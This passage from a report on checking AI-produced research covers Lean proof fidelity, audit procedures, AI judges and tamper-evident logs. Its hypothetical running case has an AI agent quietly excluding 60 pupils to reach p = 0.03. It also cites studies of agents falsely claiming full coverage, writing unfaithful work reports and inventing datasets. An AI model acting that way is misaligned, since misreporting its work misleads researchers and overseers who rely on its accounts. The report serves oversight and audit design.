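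Mirończuk's test is harder to apply, because it depends on which reasoning the author has to reconstruct. The author fails if it is the argument inside the proof, but passes if it is the reasoning that leads from Lean's acceptance to the truth of the theorem. The best way to decide is by what the paper claims. Claiming that the conjecture is true requires only the reasoning about Lean. Claiming to explain why it is true, or to introduce a new method, requires the argument itself, so this author should not make either of those claims.

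Mathematicians had a similar dispute after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 that four colours are enough for any map. A computer had checked more cases than any person could survey, and some mathematicians doubted that this amounted to a proof. Heidari and Mohseni say it was eventually accepted partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. With the 40,000 lines, people understand the program but not the strategy.

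Heidari and Mohseni would call the new theorem verified but not yet understood. They would have the paper state whether any human can explain why the result holds, and have later papers that rely on it do the same. They also want funders to pay for explaining such results, starting with those that many others depend on or whose failure would do the most damage.

The tutoring researcher cannot use the mathematician's defence, because the meaning of a p-value, unlike the validity of a proof, depends on how someone arrived at it. Someone who does not understand the exclusion therefore lacks grounds for the claim as well as an explanation of why it is true.

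If someone found a fault in Lean that affected one step of the proof, even the mathematician could not tell readers whether the step was essential or how to repair it. The mathematician could still withdraw the theorem, and so would be accountable for it.

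## Checking AI-produced results: what a passed check establishes

The mathematician with the 40,000-line proof could answer for the theorem only if the formal statement matched the conjecture. Lean cannot confirm that match. Statistical software has the same limitation, so the tutoring researcher could rerun the agent's script, get p = 0.03 again and still publish a misleading paper.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

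*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) divides every check into a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what someone runs to check it, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

The artefact may differ from what the author claimed, and the tool may report the wrong result for the artefact. A well-tested tool prevents only the second problem. In the tutoring study, the claim is that tutoring raised scores, the artefact is a script that compares 940 pupils, and the result is p = 0.03. That result is correct for the script, so more reliable software would give the same number.

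Eigner and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an artefact can match a claim. It has statement fidelity if it establishes the same conclusion about the same objects, under the same assumptions and with the same numbers. Everything the claim mentions must also exist. In statistics, the statement includes the population, the test, the error rate and any correction for multiple comparisons. An artefact also has argument fidelity if it reaches the conclusion by the author's argument. Statement fidelity is enough to check whether a result is true, but checking whether the paper's derivation is right requires both.

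### Mismatches between papers and their Lean code

A small change to a statement can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty. This makes the statement false, because an empty set has no highest point, so Lean will reject any attempted proof. Another version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it states only that for every point there is a point at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Lean's check therefore rules out mistranslations that make a theorem false, but not those that make it easier to prove.

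Such mismatches occur in published work. About 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI never said that the code in these papers stated the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. In another paper from the release, the Lean version drops the requirement that a certain object be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this omission in its documentation, according to *LeanReviewBench* (2026).

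Most translations may still be faithful. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean. All of the resulting projects compiled, meaning that Lean accepted the code, and an expert audit found 473 of the 494 items (96%) faithful to the papers. The 21 unfaithful items also compiled, so compiling could not identify them.

Changes to the argument are a lesser problem when only the truth of the theorem matters. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation behind Lean, considers mistakes in stating a problem serious but a different argument less concerning if the solution is still valid. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) holds that a formal proof needs to follow the written argument to be useful for more than a yes-or-no verdict. An author who publishes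 a written proof has to answer for that proof, and later readers may borrow its methods.

### A valid Lean proof of a faulty argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how an AI system can conceal an author's mistake by correcting it. They gave ChatGPT the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, along with a faulty proof, and asked for the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean version. Lean accepted the result, but the user's proof was still wrong.

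The change can also be harmless. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a Lean version of a correct proof about symmetric matrices. The original proof began by changing to a more convenient basis, but ChatGPT skipped that step and proved the theorem more directly. Both proofs were valid, but Lean had checked only ChatGPT's.

Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. One estimate in the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, because the two proofs add up different infinite series. In the written proof, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³ as the frequency k grows, which is fast enough for a finite total in two dimensions. In the Lean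 proof they shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which takes one more derivative. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more of the function it starts from. In a second case, about the effect of pressure, the two proofs differ in both the bound and how they derive it.

These differences do not cast doubt on the theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists it among the theorems that have a formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean file cannot establish that OpenAI's written proof is right, so referees still have to examine the written proof. They do not say that it is wrong.

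In all these cases, the code does not match the text. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof, but even a perfect checker would have accepted every example here. Bastounis and colleagues blame the usual way of producing the code, in which an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. If the author's argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by replacing that argument.

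### The limits of automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook takes a polynomial with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other variables. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial zero. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If N exists, the remark is school algebra. If N does not exist, r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

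Lean's acceptance does not show whether N exists. Lean's standard function for finding a set's smallest number returns 0 when the set is empty. For the simpler polynomial x + y − n, every n has a solution (x = n and y = 0), so N does not exist. Code using that function still sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

The theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every such polynomial, whether N exists. This would remain true even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of telling whether a program will ever stop. Roughly, such an algorithm could check whether any given n has a solution, but if every n has one, its search for an n without a solution would never end. Bastounis and colleagues construct even harder versions by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is".

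This result applies to a translator that must always give the right answer. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "undecided" or predict how often translators will fail on ordinary papers. Eigner and colleagues take it as a reason to keep a human in the loop, but mathematicians have no general method for finding out whether N exists either. A better reason is that a sentence can have two reasonable meanings, and the author knows which was intended.

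### An audit with four human decisions

Bastounis and colleagues offer no practical procedure for finding mismatches. Eigner and colleagues designed one, with four points (H1 to H4) at which a person decides:

1. **H1, before the run.** The researcher states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any interpretation that the software should not choose for itself. The software then freezes the list of claims so that the AI cannot replace a difficult one with an easier one.
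2. **Independent formulations.** The AI writes a separate artefact for each tool, always from the frozen claims and never from another tool's code. Copying code would spread one misreading to every tool. The tools should also rest on different grounds of trust, such as formal proof and numerical computation.
3. **Literal back-translation.** The AI turns each artefact back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", and compares it with the claim.
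4. **H2, after the tools have run.** The researcher reviews the interpretations that the software chose and any back-translation that matches the claim only in part.
5. **The fidelity audit.** An auditor, possibly another AI, sees the source, the frozen claims and the final artefacts, but not the reasoning of the AI that built them. The auditor works out afresh which artefact checks which claim, looks for traps such as Lean's default value of 0, and runs perturbation tests. These change one assumption, constant or piece of data at a time. If the change should matter but the check still passes, the artefact was not using that item.
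6. **H3, after the audit.** For each mismatch, the researcher can order another attempt, accept the result with a label, approve a new version of the claim, or stop. If the artefact establishes a different statement, the audit halts until the researcher has decided.
7. **H4, at the end.** The researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms doubtful entries in a "dialog report" on who decided what.

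The audit proposes one of five verdicts for each claim. If more than one applies, it uses the worst. The table lists the verdicts from worst to best.

| Audit verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact answers a different question | A test on 940 pupils for a claim about 1,000 |
| Undecided | Nobody can yet establish whether artefact and claim match | A claim with two meanings, before the author has chosen one |
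| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A correctly translated theorem for which the AI finds no proof |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by another argument | The polynomial that ChatGPT factorised correctly |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference | A Lean theorem with the author's assumptions, conclusion and argument |

A changed statement ranks below a failed proof because readers would mistake it for an answer to the author's question.

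Back-translation can fail to reveal a mistranslation. An AI system could translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean as "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one. If the system confused the two words again when translating back, the researcher would see the original sentence. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that translating back is as hard as translating faithfully in the first place.

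H2 can be manageable if the software presents the comparison well. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that sets each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper and marks any that the paper leaves unstated. An author can confirm the list without reading the Lean proofs, which saves a lot of reading when a paper's Lean version runs to about 26,000 lines. Some statements are themselves long, though. The Xena post discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large area of algebra. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

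### The claim that the largest value is 0.37

Eigner and colleagues tried the first part of their procedure on this claim: "The largest value of f(x) = x e^(−x) on [0, ∞) is 0.37." The function's slope is (1 − x)e^(−x), which is positive before x = 1 and negative after. The largest value is therefore f(1) = 1/e, or 0.36788 to five decimal places. The claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it means exactly 37/100.

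The software's rules required it to test both readings, because one could be true while the other was false. It took the rounded reading to mean that the maximum is at least 0.365 and less than 0.375.

| Tool | Exactly 0.37 | 0.37 after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram Language | Refuted | Proved |
| MATLAB | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Lean | Refuted | Proved |

Lean's proof uses the fact that t + 1 ≤ e^t for every number t. Setting t = x − 1 gives x ≤ e^(x−1), and multiplying both sides by e^(−x) gives x e^(−x) ≤ 1/e. Since f(1) = 1/e, the maximum is 1/e. MATLAB also found the value at x = 1 but could not prove that no other x gives a larger value. A report that three tools had "checked" the claim would have hidden this difference.

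The same run tested whether 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The MATLAB code checked six cases, one for each possible remainder when n is divided by 6. These cases cover every n, but that claim appeared only in a code comment, which MATLAB does not check. The back-translation flagged the unchecked step from six cases to every n.

The three tools took 91 seconds in total for both claims. At H2, an author who meant a rounded value could then keep 0.37, while one who meant an exact value would have to print 1/e. But in this test no author had meant either, because the AI had proposed the claims and the researchers had accepted them. The example therefore shows that the software can separate two readings, but not that the procedure recovers what an author had in mind.

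Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on this example. They have not measured how often their procedure finds mismatches, how much of a person's time it takes, or what a careful reader would find without it. One AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote both the back-translations and the formulations for all three tools. Starting each formulation from the frozen claims prevents the system from copying code between tools, but the system could still misread a claim the same way three times. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different model or a human reviewer.

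### Auditing the tutoring study

Eigner and colleagues have also built a statistics toolchain, which they describe but have not evaluated. It takes a data file and an analysis plan, fixes all the code in advance, and runs the analysis separately in Python and R. Before starting, it confirms that both programs have the same file, with the same number of rows.

If the agent supplied a file with the 60 pupils already removed, Python and R would both give p = 0.03. The matching results would make a software bug unlikely, but they would not show that removing the pupils was justified. With the original file and a plan to include everyone, both would give p = 0.09.

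The rest of the procedure has a better chance of catching the exclusion. A literal back-translation would read "this script compares 940 pupils", which conflicts with the frozen claim about 1,000. A perturbation test could add 20 points to one excluded pupil's score. If p stayed exactly the same, the script was not using that pupil. An auditor testing one pupil at random would have only a 6% chance of picking one of the 60, but testing 50 random pupils one at a time would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Counting the rows in the file is quicker, but it would miss a script that loads all 1,000 pupils and drops 60 later.

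The audit can detect the missing pupils only if the researcher froze a claim about 1,000 pupils. When results arrive already written up, the audit starts from the claims in the paper. If the agent's draft describes a study of 940 pupils and its script analyses 940, the audit would confirm that the two match without detecting that 60 pupils are missing.

The statistical claim is also ambiguous, in much the same way as 0.37. "Tutoring raised scores" could be checked with a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, or a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. For all 1,000 pupils, the two-sided p is 0.09 and the one-sided p is about 0.046. The toolchain would run both tests, and at the usual 0.05 threshold the claim would fail the two-sided test and pass the one-sided test.

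In statistical work, the researcher should settle the direction of the test at H1, because it is risky to leave the choice until H2. An author can decide after the run whether 0.37 was a rounded number, because that decision does not affect the value of 1/e. But a researcher who has seen both p-values may choose the favourable one. If tutoring has no effect, a two-sided test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim that it raised scores, and a one-sided test has a 5% chance. Always choosing the favourable p-value therefore doubles the risk of a false claim.

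The toolchain also corrects for multiple comparisons only if the plan specifies it, so it would not account for any analyses that the agent tried but left out of the plan.

### Whether agreement between AI reviewers adds evidence

A researcher with many claims to check could ask several AI systems whether each artefact faithfully translates its claim, and count the votes. Eigner and colleagues hold that agreement among the systems is not evidence of fidelity, because systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. Shared misreadings can make agreement misleading, but it can still be evidence if the systems are more likely to approve a faithful translation than an unfaithful one.

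*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) accepted a statement's translation into Lean only if it compiled and two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, approved it. On a random sample, this rule matched the majority verdict of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases and rarely accepted an unfaithful translation. The judges also caught errors that Lean could not. One AI agent produced compiling code for 87.2% of 227 university-level statements, but the judges accepted its translations for only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference, 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points, came from real translation errors.

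The same judges can become less useful as the models they assess improve. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a later review, also done by AI models, found translation errors in only four of them.

Adding reviewers may help less than expected. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second. The models tended to make mistakes on the same items. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of those (9%) their answer was wrong, judged against the majority view of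 100 people. These were older models working on ordinary language, so the figures may not apply to mathematics.

AI can also fail on a large scale when it checks meaning. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the faithfulness checks. Bastounis and colleagues cite Lean users who looked at the results, one of whom could not find a single accurately translated statement in one of the books.

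Votes are still useful for deciding what to examine first. Eigner and colleagues would have people review the claims on which tools disagree, interpretations differ or back-translations only partly match. They acknowledge that a claim every system misreads in the same way will not be flagged.

Asking an AI reviewer for specific differences may be more productive than asking for a vote. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT that they were concerned about one of the Navier–Stokes estimates and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In under four minutes it identified the extra derivative and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code. Their wording may have encouraged it to find something, but a mathematician can open both files at those places and see whether m + 4 has become m + 5 without trusting ChatGPT.

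## The audit trail: what it records and what it cannot show

Someone checking the finished tutoring paper could compare its claims with the final script, but could not see the analyses that the agent ran and discarded. Finding those requires a record made during the work. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what happened, who or what did it, and on what evidence, kept so that others can reconstruct the work.

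### What to record

In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) list the minimum an audit trail should record: the model and its version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs, and the changes people made afterwards. Their main example is a literature review. An agent that analyses data also produces code, intermediate files and abandoned attempts, so its audit trail should cover those too.

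| What to record | In the tutoring study | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | The agent's exact version on the day | Which system made the choice |
| Prompts | The question, and any remark that tutoring probably works | Whether the researcher's wording pushed the agent towards a result |
| Inputs | The file of 1,000 pupils | What data the agent started with |
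| Code | The line that removes 60 pupils | What the agent did to the data |
| Outputs | p = 0.09, p = 0.03 and the draft | What the agent found, including results missing from the paper |
| Decisions | The researcher's approval of a particular draft | Who accepted what, and when |
| Overrides | A draft that the researcher released after a check had blocked it | Who set a warning aside, and for what reason |
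| Failed attempts | Crashed runs and discarded analyses | How many analyses came before the published one |

The failed attempts may matter most when interpreting a p-value, because a trail that kept only the last run would make p = 0.03 look like the result of the only analysis anyone tried.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

The easiest way to get a log is to ask the agent to write one. *Stay traceable*, guidance from the publisher Frontiers, sensibly recommends a version-controlled log of prompts, model versions and dates. But it also provides instructions, to be pasted in at the end of a session, for the AI system to write the log entry and an "audit record" of what it did. A record made this way is only as accurate as the agent's account of its own work.

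AI agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs, and report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. All the files would have fitted in the models' working memory, and nobody had told the agents to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

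Reports from ordinary work have the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the session records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). In a separate collection of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, the most common fault was overstating success. One agent said its change ensured that a database's tables would exist, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the new code discarded every instruction it should have run.

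Reports also leave a lot out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 programming sessions and found that an agent's final message mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. The sessions averaged about 65 actions, so a readable summary has to omit most of them, but somebody who reads about only six or so could easily miss the removal of 60 pupils. The reports also drifted towards the agent's original plan as the work departed from it. An agent that planned to compare all the pupils and then dropped some might therefore be more likely to report the full comparison.

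The software that runs the agent can keep a better log, recording each command as it happens. Asking another AI system to compare that log with the agent's report is not yet reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this and checked 99 of the AI's verdicts by hand. They judged 63 of the claims unsupported, but the AI had accepted 37 of those 63.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined research papers written by AI agents and traced 256 numbers from 18 of them by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the one the paper reported. Searching the files for each number accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers, so the log has to connect each number to the run that produced it.

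Failing to make that connection does not prove a number wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to trace numbers automatically. People agreed with its certification of 78 out of 85 numbers, but they could also trace most of the numbers it had failed to certify. Correctly tracing a number would not catch the tutoring paper's p = 0.03, and neither would Paper Pilot's evidence check.

### Faults that the paper hides and the log reveals

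Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether logs and code help an auditor detect four faults in AI-run research. They used projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half of which had it. An AI auditor judged every case twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

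| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing performance measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, this auditor did little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. The logs and code helped with all four faults, but the auditor was still unreliable, raising a false alarm on 30% of the sound cases. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct, and a person would have to investigate them all.

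The logs in this test were also unusually easy to audit. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them. To create a data leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and then changed the log to match. An auditor would find less in a log that omitted the fault. But the auditor was a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better with the same material.

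Some of the problems Luo and colleagues found were not planted. Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data in one run and invented a dataset in another, and neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs where deliberately wrong labels should have limited it to 70% or 80%. In those runs it had replaced the supplied data or used only some of it. These problems resemble the case of the missing pupils, and Luo and colleagues could identify them because they had the code. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

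### How a hash-linked log works

A log is useful to an outsider only if its owner cannot change it without detection. Many systems protect their logs with hashes such as SHA-256, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the contents.

In a hash-linked log, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical design: the software computes an entry's hash from its contents, its sequence number and the previous hash. The tutoring log might contain three entries, shown here with invented four-character codes instead of real 64-character hashes.

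| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened file with 1,000 pupils | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Removed 60 pupils | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Compared 940 pupils, p = 0.03 | 7be2 | c09f |

Suppose the researcher later changes entry 2 to "Corrected column names". The entry now hashes to 51d0, not the recorded 7be2. The researcher can update the recorded hash, but entry 3 still refers to 7be2, so anyone who checks the links will find the mismatch.

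Someone who controls the whole log can repair that too. They put 51d0 into entry 3 and recompute its hash, which becomes, say, 8e46. All the links now match, so nothing in the log reveals the change. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 are a valid log by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genome design, acknowledges both weaknesses in the system's log.

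The solution is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone else. If a journal had received "c09f, three entries" before the change, a log ending in 8e46 would not match. The holder could also be a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. The technology matters less than who controls it, because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires outsiders to trust the operator. If the researcher rewrites the log before sending the hash, the journal's record will match the false version, so it is safer for the software to send hashes while the agent is working.

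### Events that never reached the log

Even an outside copy protects only what the log contains. If the agent removes the pupils and the log doesn't record it, the remaining entries can still pass every hash check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents one of these systems, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes testing completeness against a second record that the agent does not write. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The mail gateway delivered one message for which the agent's log contains a confirmation, apparently from a user. But the firm's authorisation server, which issues the permissions, has no record of a permission for that message. If the server's log is complete, this one message disproves the claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor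 would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log with a permission.

Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim like the firm's until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The researcher approved every change to the sample" could meet these conditions. The policy might require a signed approval for any analysis that uses fewer than 1,000 pupils. The software that runs the analyses could count the pupils in each one, and a separate system could store the approvals. A count of 940 with no matching approval would disprove the claim. If some counts were missing and the rest showed no violation, the verdict would be that nobody can tell whether the claim is true. Zhao says that even complete records cannot show what the approver understood or who bears legal responsibility.

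### Audit trails in drug research

Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations has set legal requirements for audit trails in US drug research since 1997. *Controls for closed systems*, in the government's online edition (eCFR), requires a computer to independently record the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. Changes must not obscure the earlier information. Organisations must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it covers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may inspect and copy it. They also need written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures.

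The rule relies on restricted access, tested systems and inspection, and doesn't mention hash-linked logs. A journal can ask authors for a log, but it has no inspectors to send to the computer that produced it, so it needs a hash held by someone other than the authors more than a regulator does.

Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA finalizes Q&A guidance on electronic records in clinical trials*, reported new guidance on applying the rule. According to *Guidance Breakdown*, a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group, the audit trail should capture who changed a record, what they changed, when and why. It need not include every keystroke, only deliberate actions such as saving or submitting data.

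That limit is reasonable for a person at a keyboard, but an agent can get around it by accident. If the tutoring agent had deleted the 60 pupils from the data file and saved it, this kind of trail would show the deletion and preserve the original entries. But an analysis script can skip the same pupils each time it runs without changing the file, and the file's trail would then show no change. For agents, the trail has to cover the code and each run as well as the stored data.

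Making audit trails a legal requirement has not ensured good practice. Astrix's *What the New FDA Guidance on Electronic Records and Signatures Means* reports that in 2003 the FDA announced it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirements. Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, still considers the audit-trail clause one of the most under-implemented in the field. In Buta's experience, many teams log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough.

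### Records designed for AI-assisted research

General logs are organised by time, but a reader who doubts a claim in a paper wants to start from that claim. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that organises its records by claim. Each claim has a ledger entry listing the research question it answers, the kind of evidence it needs and its status, such as planned, admitted, blocked or contradicted. A paper may state a claim as a result only after the required evidence passes a check. Blocked and contradicted claims stay in the ledger, so failed lines of work remain on record.

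Xia and Wang keep this ledger outside the agent. If it existed only in the agent's conversation, the agent could rewrite entries about its own claims, and a summary of a long session could omit the blocked claims.

In a test on 16 research tasks, with three runs of each, ResearchLoop reduced the rate of unsupported claims by 8.4 percentage points, or 63%, compared with an unstructured prompt. With so few tasks, the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08). The scoring also favoured ResearchLoop, because a script counted a claim as supported if it had a trace to evidence, and ResearchLoop supplies such traces. The system's own checks are similarly mechanical. They establish that a required file exists, has certain contents or matches its hash, so a results file with p = 0.03 would pass regardless of how many pupils were studied, unless somebody had thought to require 1,000.

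Binkyte and colleagues organise the record around files instead. Their AI Research Object packages the prompts, settings, outputs and other material from an AI-assisted task with a one-page "inspection card". They accept that the same prompt may give a different answer when run again, so readers can inspect the work but may not be able to repeat it exactly.

In their example, they removed the transcripts of the AI sessions to protect anonymous review and published hashes instead. An investigator who later obtains a transcript can use its hash to check whether it is the original, but the hash alone reveals nothing about the contents. On the card, they also state that they verified every interpretation, claim and reference. The package can support that statement only if it includes a record of the checking.

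Eigner and colleagues include in their audit procedure a dialog report, developed by Roland Hollós, that is organised around decisions in the conversation between researcher and AI. Its main measure is the number of corrections by either side, meaning turns that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. The tutoring researcher would correct the agent by telling it to put the 60 pupils back. The agent would correct the researcher if it warned against choosing a one-sided test after seeing the results and the researcher dropped the idea. The report quotes the human's words at the turning points and lists what each side contributed.

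The dialog report deliberately gives no overall "AI share". A conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and a final approval have no common unit, so any percentage would depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Eigner and colleagues add that even the correction counts describe the record and do not measure authorship. A count of zero is valid. The tutoring study would have had zero corrections in both directions, which could mean that neither side made a mistake worth correcting or that neither side looked for one. Eigner and colleagues did not produce a dialog report for their paper's worked example.

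### Zhou and Yu's recorded project

Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, tried to record an entire project. The project, which they also ran, compares provincial guidelines for science funding in China across several years. Before its main stage began, they fixed 21 measures of how well the record-keeping worked, and for each one they wrote down in advance what it could not detect. Five mechanisms produce the record:

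1. **Sealing.** The version-control program Git keeps every committed version of the project's files. At each freeze, the team lists the files with their hashes, and later changes go into a separate ledger.
2. **Provenance by hash.** Every number and claim should lead back to a source identified by its hash or by a dated version.
3. **Red-line gates.** Software scans files before they leave the project and blocks any that seem to contain protected information or wording that breaks the disclosure rules. A person can overrule the block but has to record the reason.
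4. **Separate roles.** Whoever produced a piece of work may not clear it, and AI models from other companies review it.
5. **Assembly by script.** A program builds the manuscript from registered sources, so that nobody types a reported number by hand.

#### The test that halted the project

The team had also registered a test of the project's main claim and decided in advance what would happen if it failed. A program ran the test once, on baseline data that the operator had never read, and the result was "No-Go". The team withdrew the claim, stopped production and went back to revising the protocol.

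This is the best evidence in the paper that the arrangement can constrain the people who use it. The team had decided how to respond before they knew the result, so they had no later decision to make that a favourable reinterpretation could influence. That constraint came mostly from the plan, and the record adds a way for others to confirm that the plan came first. Zhou and Yu intended to deposit the record in Zenodo, a public archive, but had not done so when they released the paper, so readers had to rely on the team's account of the order of events.

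The same arrangement would have changed the tutoring study. If the researcher had registered a comparison of all 1,000 pupils with a threshold of 0.05, the result of p = 0.09 would not have supported the claim. The agent could still have analysed 940 pupils, but that analysis could not have replaced the registered one.

#### What the figures cover

Zhou and Yu measured how completely the project had registered its claims and sources, and the results differed greatly from one measure to another.

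| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered claims with at least one item of evidence attached | 167 of 167 |
| Sampled claims whose evidence a human adjudicator judged sufficient | 10 of 30 |
| Sentences that looked like claims but had no entry in the register | 247 of 398 |
| Characters of source text with a record of where they came from | 88,598 of 88,598 |
| Passages of that text recorded as typed by a human | 0 of 488 |

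All 167 registered claims had evidence attached, but only a third of the sampled claims had enough. The sample was chosen by a formula fixed in advance, with a random seed from someone outside the data collection. Because the sample was small, the share of all claims with sufficient evidence could only be estimated roughly, and is probably between about a fifth and a half. A reader who saw only "167 of 167" would therefore have badly overestimated how well the evidence supported the claims, though claims without sufficient evidence aren't necessarily false. The adjudicator also found faults in the references to evidence, which the team sent for correction without changing the verdicts.

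That full score also depends on which claims the team registered. A program with rules fixed beforehand picked out 398 sentences that appeared to make a claim, and 247 (62%) had no entry. The program may have misjudged some sentences, but the comparison is valuable because its count of claims did not come from the team.

The 88,598 characters are the source text of the funding-guidelines project, not of Zhou and Yu's own paper. The ledger divides them into 488 passages and attributes 244 to AI models, 244 to scripts and none to human typing. Zhou and Yu warn that the ledger is weak evidence because it is self-reported. The zero is believable, since a team that wanted to exaggerate the human share would hardly have recorded it. But it doesn't show who chose the argument, because a person can direct a text closely without typing any of it.

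The only attempt by someone outside the production team to rebuild the work succeeded only with deviations. Zhou and Yu do not claim that the record-keeping improved the research, because they had no comparison project without it. They also acknowledge that the same people built the system, ran the project and judged the results.

#### A signature in place of item-by-item review

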